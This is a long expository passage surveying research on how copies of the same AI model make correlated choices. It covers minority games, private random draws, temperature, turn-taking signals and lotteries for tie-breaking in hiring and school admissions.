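Chong and colleagues then added a private random number between 0 and 1 to every agent's prompt and told the agents they could use it or ignore it. The correlation between frontier agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 with six, but barely changed with three. The frontier agents did not regain their advantage. Two trailed by 0.04 and six by 0.24, while three led by 0.03, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The lone frontier agent also lost its lead and trailed by 0.04. The result for six agents with random numbers comes from a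 single run.

This test offered agents a random number but did not make them follow it. Only 58% of the frontier agents' choices matched a simple rule of playing A when the number was below one half, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The secondary agents received numbers too, and their behaviour also changed, so the effect on the frontier agents is hard to isolate. A cleaner test would have a program outside the model make the random choice.

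The lack of an advantage also matters less to the system as a whole than to the operators who paid for the stronger model. In the run with six frontier agents and random numbers, the swings between the two sides fell almost to the level that coin flips would produce, so the random numbers may have reduced crowding even though the frontier agents still did worse than the others. One run is too little evidence to rely on, however.

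### Randomizing after a loss

An operator rarely knows how many competitors use its model, but it can see when its own agent loses. Chong and colleagues suggest, but did not test, letting the agent's recent losses determine how much it randomizes. Physicists have studied simple versions of this idea in the minority game.

*A New Stochastic Strategy for the Minority Game* (Reents, Metzler and Kinzel, 2000) analyses a rule under which winners keep their choice and each loser switches sides with probability p. With 1,001 agents and p = 0.4, the paper's formula gives a typical difference between the two sides of about 250, compared with 32 if every agent flips a coin. The difference is large because hundreds of losers switch together each round and crowd the other side. With p = 0.002, about one loser switches per round and the difference falls to between 2 and 3. The right p is roughly one divided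 by the number of competitors, so an operator needs some idea of how many there are.

Agents can correct an imbalance much faster if they all know the size of the crowd. *Cooperation amongst competing agents in minority games* (Dhar, Sasidevan and Chakrabarti, 2011) describes 2,001 people who choose between two restaurants each evening and learn the next day how many went to each. Suppose 1,041 went to one restaurant, 40 more than an even split allows. Each of them then switches with a probability of about 40/1,041, or 3.8%, and everyone at the other restaurant stays put. About 40 people switch, give or take 6, so the imbalance falls to about 6 in one evening and to 2 or 3 the next.

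This rule also largely removes the incentive to cheat. For each imbalance, Dhar and colleagues calculate a switching probability that gives a person at the crowded restaurant the same chance of winning by staying or by leaving, so someone who ignores the rule gains nothing the next day. The exception is the most even split, 1,001 to 1,000. If nobody switches then, the same 1,000 people win every evening, and Dhar and colleagues found no switching rate that removes the incentive to deviate. They suggest that everyone switch with a small probability, which briefly upsets the balance and gives the losers another chance.

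Chance can also help agents that choose among several strategies. In *A thermal model for adaptive competition in a market*, Cavagna, Garrahan and colleagues (1999) let simulated traders pick among their own strategies at random, favouring the more successful ones, with the same formula that a language model's temperature setting uses. In crowded markets, traders who always used their best strategy had produced larger swings than coin flips would. A wide range of temperatures brought the swings below the coin-flip level. Critics objected that some results at very high temperatures came from stopping the simulations too early, and Cavagna and colleagues accepted this in their *Reply to Comment on "Thermal Model for Adaptive Competition in a Market"*.

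*Generalized strategies in the Minority Game* attributes the improvement to better cancellation between groups of traders with opposite strategies. This explanation limits how far the result applies to AI agents. The traders had drawn different strategies at the start, so every crowd could have an opposing group. Copies of one language model may all have the same few strategies, and raising the temperature does not add the opposing ones.

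### Taking turns with a shared signal

Private randomness wastes some capacity because agents that choose independently sometimes collide and sometimes leave places empty. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) describes an extreme case with as many restaurants as customers, in which each restaurant can serve one person and two who arrive together both go hungry. If everyone chooses at random, only about 37% of customers eat. If four agents compete for two places, each requests a place with probability 1/2, and an overload serves nobody, they fill an average of only one place per round.

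Agents can avoid this waste by using a shared signal to take turns. If the four agents are numbered 1 to 4 and a random number is published each round, agents 1 and 2 can go when it is odd, and agents 3 and 4 when it is even. This fills both places every round without overload and gives each agent a place half the time. Identical agents that see the same draw normally act alike, but here each agent's response depends on its number.

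In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a device draws a combination of actions at random and recommends to each player its own action. No player can gain by ignoring its recommendation if the others follow theirs. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014) illustrates this with two agents that share a radio channel. An agent earns 1 if it transmits alone and nothing if it stays quiet, and both agents lose some amount if they transmit at once. If that loss is also 1 and the agents randomize privately, each transmits half the time in equilibrium and earns zero on average. If a shared coin decides who transmits, each earns 0.5 on average. The agent told to stay quiet has no reason to transmit, because that would only cause a collision.

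Nobody has to assign the turns in advance. Cigler and Faltings use a signal that has nothing to do with the channels, such as a clock or the decimal part of a stock price, and let the agents learn what each value means:

1. For each value of the signal, every agent starts by picking a channel at random.
2. If an agent transmits without a collision, it keeps that channel for that value.
3. If it collides, it gives up the channel for that value with some fixed probability.
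4. An agent with no channel for the current value watches one at random and claims it if it is free.

Private randomness is necessary here to break the tie between identical agents, but it becomes unnecessary once they have settled. Cigler and Faltings prove that the agents settle into a pattern with no collisions and no idle channels, and that the expected time to do so grows only moderately with the number of agents. They also cite a real wireless network that used the method to carry two to three times as much data as random access did. (A later section covers the random delays that computer networks use to avoid collisions.)

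The turns are fair only if the signal has enough values, because the agents settle who gets a turn separately for each value. With ten agents, one channel and ten values, an agent has a 35% chance of never getting a turn. By Cigler and Faltings' formula, the ten agents need more than 81 values to bring a standard fairness index above 0.9, where 1 means equal shares.

Operators could arrange turns most easily where the same agents compete repeatedly for the same places and someone can identify them. A charging network or a delivery-booking platform could number its registered agents, draw their turns at random and publish the result. Without such a coordinator, the agents would need a signal that all of them can see and a way to tell whether a place was free. Newcomers complicate both arrangements. In Cigler and Faltings' simulations, newcomers that tried to transmit at every value of the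 signal took too many turns from existing agents, while less aggressive newcomers got too few.

The agents must also be willing to wait. If an agent loses nothing by trying for a place, it can stubbornly keep trying until the others give up, so Cigler and Faltings recommend that access use up something of value to the agent. In some systems transmitting already uses energy, and elsewhere the venue could charge a fee. Polenakis and colleagues propose that the venue manage demand by raising prices when it expects a crowd and offering discounts when it doesn't.

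Taking turns is much harder to arrange in an open market, where traders are anonymous, come and go freely, and have no obligation to wait. An operator can still give its own agent a private random draw without anyone else's cooperation, provided the agent follows it.

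## Whether language models can choose at random

Two copies of an agent that receive the same input and make no random draws always do the same thing. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) illustrates this with the XOR game, in which two agents each choose one of two actions and score only if their choices differ. If the agents' program selects action A, both copies choose A and score nothing. Rewriting the program without adding random draws can only change which action they share.

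Two copies that randomize privately between two actions will differ at most half the time, because if each chooses action A with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p). To do better, the agents must compare their draws. Patil and colleagues analyse a protocol in which each agent broadcasts a string of random bits, and the order of the strings determines which action each agent takes. The agents all take different actions unless two of them draw the same string, which happens in about one game in 23,000 with ten agents and 20 bits each.

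Patil and colleagues also trained agents on the two-player game by trial and error, with both players running the same program. Under most training methods, the agents never scored if they always took their most likely action, and scored half the time if they chose at random according to the probabilities they had learned. Agents that ranked themselves by random numbers scored every time. Adding unstructured noise inside the network did not help. The only other method that always worked had the agents act in a fixed order.

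Independently deployed agents usually cannot exchange random draws. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how well agents can do without exchanging anything. If two agents choose among K targets using the same odds, they pick the same target with probability at least 1/K, so with eight targets they choose different ones at most 7/8 of the time. To clear all eight in four rounds, they must choose different targets every round, with eight, six, four and then two left. The probability of this is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27%. The limit holds for any model, prompt or temperature.

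### Copies that gain by differing

Language models often fall well short of this limit. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave 16 models 12 open-ended requests, such as to name a city, a colour or a positive number, and repeated each request 50 times. One version of the prompt asked only for a valid answer, another promised a reward for matching a second player's answer, and the third promised a reward for differing from it. The researchers also paid 301 people to do the task. The table shows the agreement rate, the chance that two independent answers are the same.

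| Players | No reward | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models shifted their choices in the direction the rewards favored, but copies of the same model still agreed far too often when rewarded for differing. That rate of agreement ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the averages may not hold for current models.

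The models had enough alternatives to choose from. When Ballestero and colleagues had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time. The models also understood the task. In their written reasoning, they mostly discussed choosing something obscure, but two copies that look for an obscure city can settle on the same one. Telling a model that the other player was an exact copy of it lowered agreement by only two percentage points. Giving each copy a different persona, with its own age, occupation and education, made the models behave more like people, but they still agreed more often than people did.

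### Raising the temperature

The easiest remedy to try is changing the temperature setting, which controls the randomness already built into the model. Ballestero and colleagues repeated their experiment on ten models at the lowest and highest temperatures each allowed. At the highest temperature, copies of a model agreed less often, whether they were rewarded for matching or for differing. This helped them when the goal was to differ and hurt them when it was to match. Even at that setting, people were better than the models at differing.

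A strong preference persists even at a high temperature. A model that favours one answer by 10,000 to 1 at a temperature of 1 still favours it by 100 to 1 at a temperature of 2.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) measured this effect with prompts that stated the odds, such as a request to choose one letter with probability 1/4 and another otherwise. Three models answered without reasoning first. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 cut Qwen3.8's average error from 17.6 to 9.1 percentage points, but raising it to 1.25 did not reduce the error further. Gemma 4 chose the letter with the higher stated probability in all 23,040 of its answers at unequal odds, at every temperature up to 1.5. At a temperature of 2, a fifth of its replies were unusable.

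Raising the temperature also pushes choices toward equal probabilities, even when the correct probabilities are unequal. In one of Foster's games, the correct probability of one action was 12.5%, but Gemma 4 chose it 28.1% of the time at the lowest temperature and 31.7% at the highest.

Different models can also share a favourite answer, and raising the temperature does little to change that. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, at a temperature of 1. They used software to score how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Even at a temperature of 2, with a filter to remove very unlikely words, 61.2%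 of pairs of responses from the same model scored above 0.8.

These scores overstate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20–32% of response pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8 because they answered the same prompt. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Neither team measured how similar people's answers would be.

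Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each at a temperature of 1, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. Two of these responses picked at random would both use the river metaphor about 65% of the time, even though the models generated each response independently.

### Asking the model to randomize

Models that reason before answering do not reliably follow stated odds either. Foster tested six of them with nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. When the odds were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely letter. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, whereas following the odds would have produced about 166. If an operator told its agents to sell with probability 2/3, nearly all of them would probably sell.

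Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, found the same with four models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The prompt described a rule from physics that sets the odds of two states, and every model returned the more likely state. Many replies, or the reasoning behind them, contained a remark that no random number was available.

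When the stated odds were even, some of Foster's models appeared to randomize but were following the order of the options. Gemini chose the letter named in the instruction 35% of the time when that letter came first in the list and 67% of the time when it came second, which averages to 51%. Copies of an agent usually see the options in the same order, so a near-even average across both orders would not protect them from failing together.

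Showing the models their earlier choices improved the averages but didn't make the choices random. At even odds, five of the six models chose each letter about half the time, but they switched letters 80–99% of the time from one decision to the next. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-decision sequences contained exactly five of each letter. Two agents that always alternate and start with the same letter will make the same choice every time.

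### Why step-by-step reasoning can make copies more alike

Foster also had the models play a version of matching pennies. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row wins more when the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column wins more when they differ. In the hardest version, Row's prize for Top with Left was eight times the base prize. This makes Top tempting, but a Row player who always chooses it loses to a Column player who always chooses Right. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its odds, Row chooses Top half the time however large the prize is, and Column, in this version, chooses Left one time in eight.

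The table shows how often two copies of a model, both playing Row, made the same choice in this version. Copies that randomized correctly would agree 50% of the time. In the last two columns, the model could request a random number.

| Model | Immediate answer | Reasoning | Reasoning, random number on offer | Decisions that used a random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 60% | 99% | 61% | 55% |
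| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 54% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 99% | 98% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 90% | 52% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna | not tested | 95% | 52% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not tested | 98% | 66% | 38% |

Reasoning sharply raised agreement between copies for both Qwen3.8 and Nemotron. When a model answers immediately, uncertainty in its word probabilities makes its choices vary. If it reasons first, the argument it writes makes one final answer nearly certain. The copies may word their arguments differently, but if one option looks best, most of them will choose it.

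The models often worked out that they should randomize but then did not. In all 48 replies that Foster read from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku, the model calculated equilibrium odds and then argued for a single action. In some replies it chose the action with the larger probability, and in others it broke the tie by comparing the players' joint earnings. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that it would be flipping a coin at equilibrium, added "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

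If no option looks best, the reasoning may end in a habit that all the copies share. In the version of the game without an especially large prize, Gemma 4 chose the action listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-oss-120B in games that reward matching. At higher reasoning levels, the model's arguments became more elaborate but often ended with a rule such as choosing the first option. This rule did not help the agents match, because the researchers had shuffled the options. Independently deployed agents that follow such a rule and see the same list would match even when they need to differ.

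Reasoning about the other agent is also unreliable when the agents need to split up. Yuan and colleagues had each agent predict its partner's next target before choosing its own. The predictions were more than 90% accurate when both agents had to choose the same target, but only about 30% accurate when they had to choose different ones.

Reasoning can also make copies less alike. When Ballestero and colleagues told models to think thoroughly before naming any valid answer, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%. Some reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, were also among the best at giving different answers. Those requests had many acceptable answers and no best one, so longer reasoning could lead copies to different answers. Choosing whether to sell, or which of a few time slots to book, is closer to Foster's game, because there are few options and one often looks best.

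### Giving the model a random number

Giving models a random number largely solves the problem of following stated odds. Foster gave the six models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and let them decide whether and how to use it. They all used it in nearly every stated-odds decision. Their average errors fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce in samples of that size.

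In the game, where the models had to work out the odds themselves, they used the tool much less consistently. Haiku requested a number in 98% of the Row decisions in the table, and its copies agreed about half the time. Gemma 4 requested one in 1%, and its copies still nearly always agreed. Across all versions of the game, an opponent who knew a model's habits could still earn about 4–14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Against the other two, Haiku and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

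This may explain why random numbers helped so little in the minority-game pilot with 11 agents, where the prompt did not state any odds. The models could use a random number, but they first had to decide whether to randomize and with what odds.

The number must also be private. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, found that reasoning models sometimes base their random choices on any number in the prompt. They put agents in groups of four and asked each to decide whether to participate, with a target of one third of the group. The loss was the squared difference between the share that participated and that target. The prompt did not mention randomness, but in most conditions it included an identifier, such as a long random number.

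GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash usually participated if the identifier fell in the lowest third of its possible range. This worked well when each agent had its own random identifier. The variance formula gives an expected loss of 0.056 for four independent agents, and the measured losses were between 0.041 and 0.051.

When all four agents saw the same identifier, 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with about 20% if the agents had chosen independently at the same participation rates. The losses rose to 0.21 for Sol and 0.19 for Gemini, close to the 0.22 that the formula gives for identical agents. The participation rate stayed about the same, so an operator that tested only its own agent would not have noticed the problem.

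Identifiers can fail even when each agent has a different one. Many computer systems use identifiers that begin with the time of creation, so those created at the same moment start with the same digits. With present-day dates, these digits are near the bottom of the range. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the agents such identifiers, 95% of Sol's agents and 93% of Gemini's participated, instead of a third.

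Using different models might not help in such cases. Given the same identifiers, Sol and two Gemini models made the same choice 91–95% of the time, compared with the 53% expected if they had chosen independently. Telling every agent to participate at random with probability 1/3, independently of the others, only partly helped. With a shared identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous.

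Identifiers also make choices predictable to outsiders. In another test, Ezaki and colleagues asked models to send a random 1% of customer requests to a human reviewer. Sol chose 17 of 1,008 requests, all among the 18 whose identifiers fell in the lowest 1% of the range. Anyone who knew this and could choose their request's identifier could avoid review.

Supplying a private random number fixed both problems. In all 768 decisions in the group task, the three models that received a number participated exactly when it was below 1/3. In the review task, four models followed the number in at least 1,004 of 1,008 decisions. However, only six of those numbers required a review, so the test provides little evidence about rare actions.

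### Letting the model set the odds

An outside program can also make the draw itself. Wang gave models a tool that worked like a weighted die and let each model decide whether to roll it, what odds to use and whether to follow the result. In the test, 81 agents on a grid each held one of three roles and tried to avoid sharing a role with any neighbour. Each agent saw only its six neighbours and remembered nothing between rounds.

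Agents in such a grid can get stuck. Suppose one of an agent's neighbours shares its role, two hold the second role, and three hold the third. Switching to either of the other roles would create more conflicts, so an agent that always takes its best option keeps its role, and the conflict remains until some agent makes a temporarily worse move.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of the four models that regularly did so. In this position, its average probabilities were 74% for staying, 26% for the switch that added one conflict and 0.3% for the switch that added two. When Wang asked for a reason, Opus explained its switches by pointing out that the neighbour faced the same situation and that the conflict would remain if both stayed. The 81 Opus agents removed every conflict by round 22 in one run and by round 34 in a second. The other three models had the same means of randomizing but hardly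 ever used it when stuck. After 40 rounds, GPT-6.2 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each had 17 conflicts left, and Qwen3.8 had 22.

Wang also had 12 agents travel in opposite directions along three lanes, and found that more randomness did not always help. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which usually repeated its answers, the die cut the average number of blocked agents from about three per round to under 1.5. Opus varied its answers even without a die, and its lanes took longer to settle into one-way traffic when it had one. Wang ran each combination of model and die only twice, so the differences may partly reflect chance.

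### Roles and numbers for each agent

Agents with different roles can act differently without randomness, but they need a rule that connects each role to an action. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of a model, one named Leader and the other Follower, collect eight balls. If both reached for the same ball, neither got it. At a temperature of zero, the pair never finished within the ten-step limit, because neither name indicates which ball to take. After each collision, both agents changed their choice in the same way and collided again.

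The agents did much better when each was prompted to work out whether a target needed one agent or both, and then to take the share that matched its role. For example, both agents could list the balls in the same order, with the Leader taking the first and the Follower the second. In tasks where the agents had to split up, this prompt raised the success rate to 99%, from 73% for agents that tried to predict each other. The prompt did not lower the success rate in tasks where both agents had to choose the same target, but a higher temperature did.

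Numbers alone are no more reliable than titles. When Ezaki and colleagues numbered their four agents 1 to 4, Sol's agents participated 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of the time, in that order. On average, 2.3 of the four participated, well above the target of 1.3.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copies of a model can coordinate when they know they are copies. Thirteen models played single-round games without communication, and the prompts stated that the other players ran the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to +1 for the best, with 0 for the equilibrium benchmark. In two-player games that rewarded players for choosing different actions, several smaller models scored below −0.5, but Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the benchmark in nearly every type of game.

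That success is surprising, because copies with identical inputs cannot beat coin flips on average in a symmetric game like the XOR game. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the agents had no player number to break the tie, but in their setup one copy played as Player 1 and the other as Player 2. The stronger models may have used this difference to break the tie. The smaller models also played in teams of interchangeable agents, where most of these models scored below the benchmark in nearly every game with three actions. The researchers did not test the two stronger models in teams because of the cost.

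A platform could give its agents numbers and a rule, as in the turn-taking schemes for charging points, but operators that have no contact with each other have nobody to provide them.

### Separating the odds from the draw

These experiments suggest that the model should set the odds and ordinary code should make the draw. The model reads the case and returns a probability for each option in a fixed format, for example 70% for holding and 30% for selling. A short program checks that the probabilities add up to 100%, draws a private random number and carries out the corresponding option. Because the program makes the draw, the model cannot skip it or replace it with a number from the prompt.

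Existing work supports parts of this design. The models in Sinishaw and colleagues' games returned probabilities in a fixed format. Ezaki and colleagues recommend that trusted code generate a fresh random number for each decision. They suggest that code could also make the selection, but did not test this. Each operator's code must make its own draws, using its own seed and no shared inputs such as an order number.

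A model given a random number can still use the wrong odds. With a random number available, Gemini chose Top in 78% of its Row decisions in the hardest version of Foster's game, instead of the correct 50%. Nemotron randomized in nearly every decision, but as Column it chose Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%. Silva (2024), in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, found that the models of that time did well in familiar games but worse after slight changes to the rules. If the odds are extreme, the random draw has little effect on the choice, as with Wang and Saxena's simulated traders.

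The right odds may also depend on facts missing from the prompt, such as the number of competitors or, for the minority game's rate r*(f), the share of agents that use the same model. The operator or venue would have to supply these figures, or the code would have to adjust the odds after each result.

Even with private draws, agents remain correlated if their probabilities rise and fall together. Suppose every agent sells with probability 0.9 on half of days and 0.1 on the other half. The agents draw independently on any given day. Across all days, each sells half the time, with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The shared probability is always 0.4 above or below that average, so the covariance between two agents is 0.4² = 0.16, and their correlation is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. Private draws therefore help, since the correlation would be 1 if each agent always took its likelier option. But with a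 correlation of 0.64, the share of a million agents that sell still varies as much as it would with about 1.6 independent agents. The correlation falls further only if the shared probability varies less from day to day or the agents use different probabilities.

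## Random tie-breaking and lotteries between near-equal options

An operator sacrifices the least by adding chance where its agent has no good reason to prefer one option to another. If two products or job applicants get the same score, the choice has to depend on something irrelevant, such as their position in a list, alphabetical order or a bias in the model. A hundred shopping agents running on the same model and choosing between the same two equally good kettles may all order the same one. If each agent chose independently at random, the orders would split about evenly and no buyer would be worse off.

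### How shopping agents break ties

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, asked language models to recommend one of two products with matching ratings and specifications. When the prices were also equal and neither listing contained a marketing claim, every model chose the first product nearly every time. In models that responded strongly to price, this preference worked much like a tie-breaker, because they switched to the second product once the first cost about 3% more. GPT-4o mini switched only when the difference reached 14%, and two weaker models only when it passed 80%. All of these models are now old.

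Models differ in which position they favour. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first-listed product by 90 percentage points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku avoided it. When the products were more closely matched, order significantly affected 13 of 17 models, and most of these preferred the product they viewed second. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) also reports large position effects that differ between models. These biases may therefore happen to split the choices of agents on different models, but not those of agents on the same model.

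In marketplaces where agents negotiate, the first option may be the first offer to arrive. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites an experiment called Magentic Marketplace, in which responding quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did.

If an agent always takes the first of several equal options, its operator can make it break ties at random by shuffling the list before the agent sees it. Each operator has to shuffle separately, because if a platform shuffles once and shows every agent the same list, they will still all buy the same product. Shuffling is also risky with a model that would pay 80% more for whichever product is listed first, since it makes the model's expensive mistakes random but no less frequent. It is safer to have such a model score each option separately and let ordinary code break the ties.

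### What a random pick costs

Suppose the best option has score s, and the agent picks at random among all options that score at least s − δ. If it picks option i with probability pᵢ, its expected loss is

Σ pᵢ(s − sᵢ) ≤ δ

A random draw among options within δ of the best loses at most δ. At an exact tie, δ is zero and the draw loses nothing. A coin flip between two options that are two points apart loses one point on average.

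Scores are usually estimates, so a small lead may mean very little. If two applicants score two points apart, each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of five points, and the employer knows nothing else, the higher scorer is the better applicant only about 61% of the time. An employer that always picks the higher scorer relies on evidence slightly better than a coin flip, and every employer with the same model relies on the same evidence.

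Near-ties also show up as disagreement between models. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on model multiplicity, which occurs when many models are equally accurate overall but disagree about individual cases. An arbitrary choice, such as a random seed, often determines which of these models a developer ends up with. If half of the equally good models would accept a job applicant and half would not, the decision depends on that choice rather than on anything the employer knows.

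### Three ways to run the draw

Suppose four applicants with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 compete for one place. An employer that flips a coin only at exact ties takes the applicant with 0.9, because there are no ties. This rule never picks a lower-scoring applicant over a higher-scoring one, but it rarely randomizes when scores have several decimal places. It suits coarse ratings, such as marks from 1 to 5, where many applicants share the same mark.

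A band lottery treats scores within some margin as equal. With a margin of 0.1, the employer flips a coin between the two leading applicants. The expected score is 0.85, which is 0.05 below the top applicant's score.

A weighted lottery gives every applicant a chance proportional to their score, here 45%, 40%, 10% and 5%. The expected score falls to 0.75, and the two weak applicants have a combined 15% chance of beating two much stronger ones, which may be hard to defend. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to weighted lotteries on these grounds. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) illustrates his objection with two patients who need the same kidney, one with a 99% chance of survival and the other with 1%, where it would be very unfair for the second patient to win.

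Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery, which gives the strongest candidates places outright and allocates the rest by a draw among people near the cut-off. They tested it on Swiss records of unemployed people, imagining a programme for those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year, with room for a quarter of the people in the records. The usual method selects the quarter with the highest predicted risk, and about 63% of them did stay unemployed that long. In the partial lottery, the top eighth got places outright, and the next quarter entered a draw for the remaining half of the places. The share who stayed unemployed for at least a year was only 0.8% lower than under the usual method.

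They did better by using model multiplicity to decide who should enter the draw. They trained 11 versions of a model on random halves of the data and gave a place to everyone whom all 11 versions put in the top quarter. The others entered a lottery weighted by the share of versions that had put them there. With one common type of model, the lottery allocated 32% of the places, and the hit rate was 64.1%, compared with 64.3% without a lottery. An equally large lottery around the cut-off had a hit rate of 63.7%. People on whom the versions disagree therefore seem closer to a real tie than people who score near the cut-off.

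### Five employers and a borderline applicant

Suppose five employers use the same screening model, and each interviews everyone who scores at least 70. A hundred applicants score between 65 and 75, half of them below 70. An applicant who scores 69 has the same score with all five employers, so all five refuse an interview.

Now suppose each employer interviews everyone above 75 and uses its own lottery to pick 50 of the 100 applicants in the band. The applicant who scored 69 has a 50% chance of an interview at each employer, so the chance that all five refuse is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%.

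| Rule within the band | Chance that all five refuse a score of 69 | Chance that all five refuse a score of 71 | Applicants with no interview, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cut-off at 70 | 100% | 0% | 50 |
| Separate lotteries | 3.1% | 3.1% | about 3 |
| One lottery number for all employers | 50% | 50% | about 50 |

The employers hold 250 interviews with applicants from the band under every rule, but the shared cut-off gives them all to the same 50 people, five each. With separate lotteries, someone who scores 71 gets two or three interviews on average instead of a guaranteed five. Each employer's interviewees from the band also have slightly lower scores, averaging 70 points instead of 72.5 if scores are spread evenly across the band.

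Employers that want to favour higher scores can weight the lottery towards them and keep most of its benefit. If applicants scoring below 70 have a 40% chance of acceptance at each of five employers and those scoring above 70 have a 60% chance, the chance of being refused by all five is 7.8% for the lower group and 1.0% for the higher group.

Interviewing more people does not increase the number who get jobs. If each employer hires ten people from the band, 50 of the 100 remain jobless whichever rule the employers follow. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make this their main reply to the worry that a shared algorithm locks people out. They point out that when the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture leaves as many people jobless as a mix of algorithms does, though perhaps different people. They grant that an interview can bring practice and confidence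 but see little value in passing a screening that leads to neither an interview nor a job.

Their reply is weaker when the number of places isn't fixed. If the five employers were lenders and each applicant wanted one loan, separate lotteries would let about 97 of the 100 borrow instead of 50, though the lenders would carry the extra risk. Speech recognition has no quota either, since a voice assistant can learn to recognize one more person's speech without losing the ability to recognize another's.

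### Why each employer needs its own draw

The last row of the table shows what happens if a screening company gives each applicant one random number and all five employers use it. An applicant refused by one employer is then refused by all five. About 50 of the 100 applicants get no interview, the same number as under the cut-off, though the lottery changes which applicants they are. If three of the employers used the shared number and the other two drew their own, each applicant would in effect have three draws, and the chance of being refused by all five would be 12.5%.

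School admissions offer evidence on this difference. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) explains that schools often rank students only in broad groups, such as those with a sibling at the school, and need a lottery within each group. Under single tie-breaking, each student has one lottery number for all schools, while under multiple tie-breaking, each school runs its own lottery. Hedden and Raghavan compare single tie-breaking to an algorithmic monoculture and multiple tie-breaking to a mix of algorithms.

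*Rules, Choice, and Chance* (Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues, 2026) models school admission lotteries in New York City and Chile. New York gives each student one lottery number for all its high schools. In a simulation fitted to the city's published totals, 1.5% of the luckiest tenth of students got no place at any school on their list, compared with 44.1% of the unluckiest tenth. In the luckiest tenth, 71.8% got their first choice, compared with 13.3% in the unluckiest. The Chilean system in the study drew separately for each school, and the gap in first choices between the luckiest and unluckiest tenths was only 16 percentage points.

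The two places differ in many other ways, so a better test is to try a single number within Chile. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reran the assignment of 124,492 Chilean students, using their real lists of preferred schools but giving each student a single number. Outcomes again depended much more on a student's luck.

Giving each Chilean student a single lottery number, instead of running a separate lottery at each school, raised the share who got their first choice from 53.9% to 56.1%. With separate lotteries, a student who draws badly at a favourite school may draw well at another and take a place from someone who wanted that school most. A single number makes this less common because the students with the best numbers mostly get their favourite schools and leave places at the others free.

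The share of students without a place rose by only 0.39 percentage points. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) explains that if every student lists every school, the number who get a place does not depend on the tie-breaking rule. School places, like jobs, are limited, so separate lotteries mainly prevent one bad draw from hurting a student's chances at every school.

Employers can get separate random draws from the same screening company. Hedden and Raghavan note that a monoculture need not be deterministic, and one company could score an applicant once and then draw a new random number for each employer.

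### Evidence of repeated refusal

These examples matter because real systems tend to refuse the same people. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of nine commercial models for text, images and speech, based on 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022. In every setting, the models all failed or all succeeded on the same case more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When one model improved, it mostly helped people whom other models already served correctly.

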